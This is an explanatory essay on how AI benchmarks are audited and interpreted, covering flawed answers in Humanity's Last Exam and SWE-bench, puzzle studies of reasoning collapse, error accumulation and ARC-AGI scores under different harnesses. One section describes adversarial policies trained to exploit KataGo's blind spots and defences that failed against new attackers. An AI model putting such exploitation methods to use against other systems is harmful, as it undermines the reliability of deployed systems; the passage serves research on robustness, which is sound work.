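Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published papers directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers, according to the company's summary quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using its own literature agent and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the organisers' incentives for building the test. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's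 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* (The Decoder).

The exam's makers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts checked each question, and its author could reply. The experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure was 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when the makers counted every question on which even one expert dissented. For the whole public set, they estimated 15.4% from a sample of 200, with a margin of error of about five points either way.

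Phan and colleagues argue that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, so the answers may not be in print. That is a fair reason not to treat every disputed answer as wrong, but outsiders cannot confirm unpublished answers, and a model that disagrees with one may be right.

Audits have found similar problems in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench gives a system real bug reports from open-source software, and the system must change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a "human-validated subset" that was supposed to be free of bad items. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which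 make up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A system that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score at most 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time. Nobody had filtered these problems to defeat current models, but as models learn to solve the sound problems in any fixed test, the flawed ones make up a growing share of the failures. The problems that models still fail on a nearly solved benchmark therefore need the closest checking.

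OpenAI advised researchers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

These percentages cover different groups of questions and different kinds of fault:

| Audit | Questions covered | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, Humanity's Last Exam | 321 chemistry and biology questions | 29% contradicted by published papers |
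| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | About 18% disputed by experts |
| The exam's makers | Sample of 200 from the exam | 15.4% disputed by experts |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% with flawed tests |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | All tasks (estimate) | About 30% broken |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is the highest because the auditors checked only problems that systems often failed. If every other problem were sound, the figure for the whole set would be 16.4%.

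### Failures found by training an opponent

A more direct way to find failures is to train another program to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this with KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Their trained opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the trick and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

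KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who are just trying to play well. Its 97% loss rate applies only to opponents built to exploit it, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often KataGo would lose to anyone else. The losses do disprove the claim that a program that beats the best human players must understand every position a competent player would.

This failure is more informative than the ones in the diagonal proofs, which no predictor can avoid. Wang and colleagues found that the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training against them, so the failure is unlikely to be a quirk of one program. Benchmark makers can apply the same check to filtered questions by testing models they did not use as filters.

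Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained opponents. A high win rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist new ones.

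People often collect language models' failures because the failures are embarrassing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) turns this habit into a benchmark of 544 easy prompts, chosen partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them. In one, the model is given a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

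The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and four closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is expected, because four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

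## Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Researchers use puzzles whose size they can increase one step at a time to measure how a system's performance changes as a task gets harder, since a collection of failures gives little idea of this. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length while the rules stay the same.

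Puzzles are easy to score, because a short program can replay the moves and find the first illegal one. There is no answer key for experts to dispute, as there was with Humanity's Last Exam. Puzzles also reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. A model may never have seen a particular arrangement of blocks, but solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the method is almost certainly in its training data.

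### What Apple's researchers found

In June 2025 a group at Apple published the most widely discussed study of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to know whether "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are better at solving problems or have just seen more exam questions. Ordinary mathematics tests could not settle this. The models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on it, which suggests that the older questions had leaked into the training data. The researchers turned to four puzzles instead:

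| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Get n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
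| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The study compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The analysis used 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, keeping only those in the requested format. The Claude and DeepSeek models were allowed up to 64,000 tokens. With 25 answers, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain, but sampling noise would not explain a fall to zero.

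On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The models wrote more working as the puzzles got larger, until close to the point of collapse, and then wrote less, although most answers were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often reached the right solution early in its working and then went on to explore wrong ones. It tended to find the right solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on the hardest.

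"The Illusion of Thinking" got its most surprising result when it put a solution method in the prompt. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, yet the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the standard recursive procedure, which determines every move. For Checker Jumping, it gave a search procedure that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. The Checker Jumping failure is less surprising, because a model following that procedure step by step still has to find the solution.

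Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise. They acknowledged that the puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning.

### Whether the answers were too long

Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credits to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He objected that large Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more text than the models could produce. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Apple's group has since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

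The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that the models cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good reply, because stopping early would leave the list unfinished without causing an illegal move.

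Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he could not afford enough trials for a firm figure. Apple's group replies that well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compares the request to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

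Both sides are partly right because they are measuring different things. Running the program produces the list of moves, so by Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that can run code can solve the puzzle. But reproducing a famous program is weak evidence that a model could work out the solution to a puzzle nobody has written about.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Apple's group had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which can't get more than five pairs across. The scoring program marked every model wrong on these puzzles. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the puzzle to five pairs or fewer and argue that their finding stands because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves.

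In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. On solvable river crossings, Gemini did far better than the models Apple had tested. It had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple used for two and three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four. It did worst with four and especially five pairs in a boat that held three, where it also used the most tokens.

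The 100-pair puzzle is much easier than it sounds. Two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Each person stays with their own agent, so no trip can break the rules, and the crossing takes 197 trips. Five pairs in a boat for three have no such routine, so the solver has to search among many trips that don't lead to a solution. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and anyone who plots success against it may mistake a change in the kind of puzzle for a limit of the model's ability.

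Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection about length directly on the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, with problems starting at four disks, and in most trials they kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

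They infer that the larger puzzles are hard because of their structure, not because of the length of the output. Their first experiment is evidence against output length as the cause, but models may also fail on larger puzzles because more moves give them more chances to make a mistake. An eight-disk puzzle needs at least 255 correct moves, however many requests they are spread over, and a single illegal move makes the attempt fail.

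### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes a sequence of t moves with probability pᵗ. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost never | Almost never | 4% |

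A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks about a third of the time. With 15 disks, its chance of success is about 6 in a quadrillion, although its ability to work out each move is the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a model can complete a task of ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a 50% success rate, this is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the longest task the model can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer.

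A constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, but its accuracy had collapsed by eight. A constant error rate per move that gave 95% success with five disks would still give about 66% with eight. The models must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number attached. It then receives words one after another and has to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 steps.

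The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of mistakes. The models' next answers got worse as that share rose, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models from the same Qwen3 family were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Working through the sums also let models handle far more steps at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

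Since reasoning models resisted that effect, something else probably caused their collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that the cause is imprecise attention, the mechanism by which a language model picks out the relevant parts of the text so far. Small inaccuracies add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

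accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two. Since each disk doubles the number of moves, Raju and Netrapalli's curve takes a model from near-perfect to mostly failing with just two more disks.

They tested the formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a rule that determines every move, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The formula fitted well there and in most other tasks, while a constant error rate fitted poorly. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the results followed the curve only after the researchers made it use one fixed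 method. They suspect it had been switching methods depending on the numbers' length. The results show that a steep collapse is compatible with many small errors, but they don't prove that attention is the cause, because a formula with two adjustable numbers for each model and task could fit many falling curves.

Apple's group also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness removed from its choice of words. Its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, or slightly smaller ones, which the group took as evidence that bad luck in sampling doesn't explain why long answers fail. But a model with imprecise attention makes mistakes even without randomness, and it makes the same ones every time.

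### A million moves without a mistake

If errors accumulate, catching each one as it happens should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, and called it afresh for every move:

1. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
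2. The model gave the next move and the position it would lead to.
3. The software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such replies were more often wrong.
4. It collected further replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call.

The system made no errors. If, for simplicity, the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, a system that accepts an answer once it leads by k votes will be wrong about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ of the time, where p is the accuracy of a single vote. With 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero.

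Voting helps only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced these repeated errors.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This is evidence against the view that the structure of larger towers makes them harder. When the model is given only the current position and the strategy, a move with 20 disks is no harder than a move with a few.

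The result provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The result does show that a model's failure when working alone is weak evidence about what a system built around that model can do.

### Changing a familiar problem

A model that does well on a famous puzzle may have memorised the solution. Researchers can test this by changing a detail so that the same method still works but the memorised answer is wrong. In 2023 Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, where 45 + 36 is 82. The models could often do some of the altered tasks but did much worse than on the usual versions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in GSM8K's word problems. Every model tested scored lower when the numbers changed, and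 adding an irrelevant remark that looked relevant cut scores by up to 65%.

Developers have since replaced all of those models, and the old scores don't show how the new models would perform. Later tests of the same kind show less sign of memorisation. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming the functions and variables in C programs did not hurt models' performance. Raju and Netrapalli gave the Hanoi disks random labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and the results still followed the curve they expected from accumulated errors. Neither test changes the rules as much as Wu's did, so a model might pass both and still struggle with an unfamiliar number system.

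### Which failures point to a missing ability

The error calculation helps tell these failures apart. A model that can make each kind of move reliably should nearly always solve a short puzzle. At 99% accuracy per move, it should complete an 11-move crossing 90% of the time. The models Apple tested mostly failed this puzzle, and Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth move, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes 24 moves, which should succeed 79% of the time at the same accuracy, but the models' performance collapsed there too. Neither a plausible build-up of small errors nor the length of the answer explains these failures.

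These models therefore lacked a reliable way to solve short puzzles of an unfamiliar kind. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. The weakness seems to have been shrinking already in 2025, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on other crossings. The two copies of Gemini that shuffled four disks back and forth also seem to have had trouble planning, because their moves were legal. But one copy working alone did better, so part of the trouble may have come from how the researchers had the two take turns.

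On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight or more disks, the models began correctly but made a mistake partway through, and they did no better when given the solution method. A small model succeeded once software checked each step. The most likely cause is that errors accumulated over many steps, though with 13 or more disks the token limit alone was enough to make the models Apple tested fail. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which is a flaw in the test, so failing them is not evidence about any model's ability.

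Newer studies still report collapses. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size. They take a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching, because a model following a real method would get worse gradually. But on the Tower of Hanoi, a model that follows the right method with 99.9% accuracy per move would fall from 88% success with seven disks to 2% with twelve.

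*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro solves Blocks World problems by listing which blocks have to come off first and dealing with them in order. Its reasoning gets longer in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas Apple's group saw effort shrink in earlier models.

The cause of a failure matters to someone deciding whether to use such a model because the remedies differ. If errors accumulate, software can check each step or a program can do the repetitive part. If the model can't find a plan, checking its steps will only show that it has failed. Mistakes matter less in many real jobs than in these puzzles, since a person can often notice and correct them. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their adding task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a system has many more possible actions and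 may have several good plans to choose from.

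## Tests of learning something new

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi may only be applying a method it learned in training. Some researchers would rather know whether a system can learn something new, and an old experiment with IQ tests helps explain why.

### A program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines. It searches each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify its type, then applies a rule written for that type. For a number sequence, it checks whether the numbers rise by a constant amount, grow by a constant factor or follow one of a few other patterns common in IQ tests. The program averaged 96 over twelve tests, compared with about 100 for the average person.

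Sanghi and Dowe retyped most questions in a format the program could handle. When it couldn't take in a multiple-choice question at all, such as one with pictures, they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average. It had no rules for most of the question types they listed, including odd one out and questions about directions. Its average score depends heavily on the mix of tests. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four, including scores of 59 and 60.

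Nobody would expect this program to learn a job, follow a recipe or understand a joke, although most people with an IQ of 96 can do all three. An IQ test works for people because those who do well on number sequences also tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Psychologists have checked this by testing large numbers of people, but it doesn't apply to the program, where nothing connects number sequences to any other ability. The guess rate discussed earlier therefore depends on who or what takes the test. It is low for people, who seldom have a ready-made rule for each type of question, and very high for programs written for the test.

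Sanghi and Dowe attributed their 2003 program's success to the fixed list of questions. A judge in Turing's conversation game can choose each question based on the last answer, which makes it much harder to prepare a program in advance. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that intelligence researchers write a unique set of tests for a computer to take. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the small 2003 program had already done quite well on the standard tests. A unique set would at least have stopped the programmers from studying the question types beforehand.

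### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet built a whole theory of testing on that precaution. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore turned his definition, efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. Leaving out the terms that weight different tasks and ways of training, it is

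intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that training did not supply. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 0.5, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If the first needs 90 units of experience and the second needs 9,990, the first scores 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the second scores 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005. The first system's score is 100 times higher on Chollet's measure, but the two would score the same on a benchmark that recorded only how well they played.

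Chollet also wanted a situation to count as new only if neither the system nor its developers had encountered it. By that standard, the IQ program showed almost no intelligence, because its developers had analysed the question types and written the rules themselves.

One reason to use artificial tasks is that they can control for what a model has already practiced, which realistic tasks can't. If a model drafts a good contract, nobody can say how many similar contracts were in its training data. A made-up puzzle can avoid this problem if it requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which nearly everyone has from early childhood: objects hold together, things can be counted, shapes can be symmetrical, and some things move with a purpose. If every test-taker starts with that knowledge and no practice, differences in their scores should come from differences in how well they learn.

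But no one can measure the priors and experience of a language model trained on trillions of words, so the first two versions of Chollet's benchmark report the share of puzzles solved, which is another measure of skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

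### A grid puzzle and a game

In the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers. Here is one pair from a puzzle in Chollet's public set, where 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
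Before           After
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0 0      0 0 3 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0      0 3 4 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 3 0      0 0 3 4 3 0
0 0 0 3 0 0      0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In one pair of grids from the puzzle, two black cells turn yellow. This pair fits the rule that a black cell turns yellow if the cells immediately to its left and right are green, but other pairs don't. They contain green outlines several cells wide, and everything inside them turns yellow, while black cells next to a green line that encloses nothing stay black. The intended rule is to fill any area enclosed by green with yellow. The solver must then apply this rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

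ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but has puzzles that are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". So, as with the filtered benchmarks, the low scores at each version's launch resulted partly from its design.

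One of the games, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so they have to make moves and watch what changes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in September 2026, played the game when it could also write and run code. It first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

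The score in ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether a player finishes a game and how many moves it takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, defines action efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they see it. It counts the benchmark as beaten when a system is at least as efficient as people, averaged over all the private games. Someone who solves a maze in 40 moves has learned more from each move than someone who needs 400. The measure leaves out computing time and whatever the system learned before the test.

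To set a standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the public game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From 3% to 100%

When ARC Prize published its paper on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, the best score by a leading model was 3.0%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Most of the later figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the details for one model come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

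| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best leading model | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% (Astra, two harnesses) |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
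| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The November entries don't specify which harness was used. GPT-6's score on the same list is 99.95%, far above Astra's score on the stricter harness, so the November scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

In July, GPT-5.6 solved more than 90% of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and scored under 8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, although both are supposed to test how well a system learns something new. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games. Either working out a rule from given examples is a different skill from finding it by experiment, or the grids had become a familiar kind of puzzle by then. Keeping the test puzzles private stops models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training them on thousands of similar puzzles. "Definitional alignment before capability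 alignment" raises a related worry, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

The games could become familiar in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team credited stronger logical reasoning for the jump to 30%. But it also reports that Opus 5's gains were narrower on a private test with other puzzle games. Training aimed at this genre could produce that pattern.

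### What the two harnesses measure

The harness determines what information a model can see when it chooses its next move, which matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of moves to learn. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the GPT-5.6 family, write out private reasoning before each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it.

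OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long (known as compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and its headline comparison doesn't show how much each setting contributed because both changed together. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores come from a standardised set-up, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair.

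Since September ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. These are Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

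| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure measures how well Astra learns a game when it must also decide, at every move, what to write down before it loses the rest of its reasoning. It is the better figure for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well Astra learns a game with the memory it has in OpenAI's own products, which is what a customer would want to know. The 99.9% is also the better evidence of what Astra can do under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires success in only one suitable set of conditions.

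Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. That makes memory very important, but the article's title goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games, and similar settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games. Astra did far better than Sol in both setups, so much of the improvement must come from the model.

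ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now thinks the leading models either fail to figure out how a game works or, once they do, play about as efficiently as a person.

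### Correct answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule in words as well as give the finished grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around a basic idea such as "inside" or "above", and judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's author had in mind.

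When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules relied on superficial features much more often than people's did. In the puzzle above, "green on the left and right" would be a rule of this kind if every outline happened to be one cell wide. Text also allows rules that would never occur to someone looking at colours, such as keeping the shape with the higher number.

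With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they often produced the intended rule alongside an incorrect grid. Scoring only the grids therefore understated the models' ability to abstract with images and overstated it in the other format. Checking the rules also has a weakness, since the rule a model produces may not be the one that led to its answer.

That study tested models that are more than a year old, so it doesn't show how often the newest ones rely on such rules. Models probably rely on them less in the games, because a wrong idea about how something moves will usually produce a wrong prediction within a few turns. ARC Prize was also able to read the notes that Astra kept. In one game, Astra recorded the length of each coloured arm and planned its moves in a shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which looks like a working description of the mechanism.

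### Whether the scores predicted anything else

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. This is true with the Provider Adapter, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement in that set-up. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It adds that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

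ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* made a more ambitious claim, that the games' demands of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation are "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". If so, a model's score should give some indication of how well it does outside the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, but OpenAI says it had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, and beaten a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI picked these successes, but a few are enough to show that the low score didn't reflect a general inability to plan or to cope with new situations.

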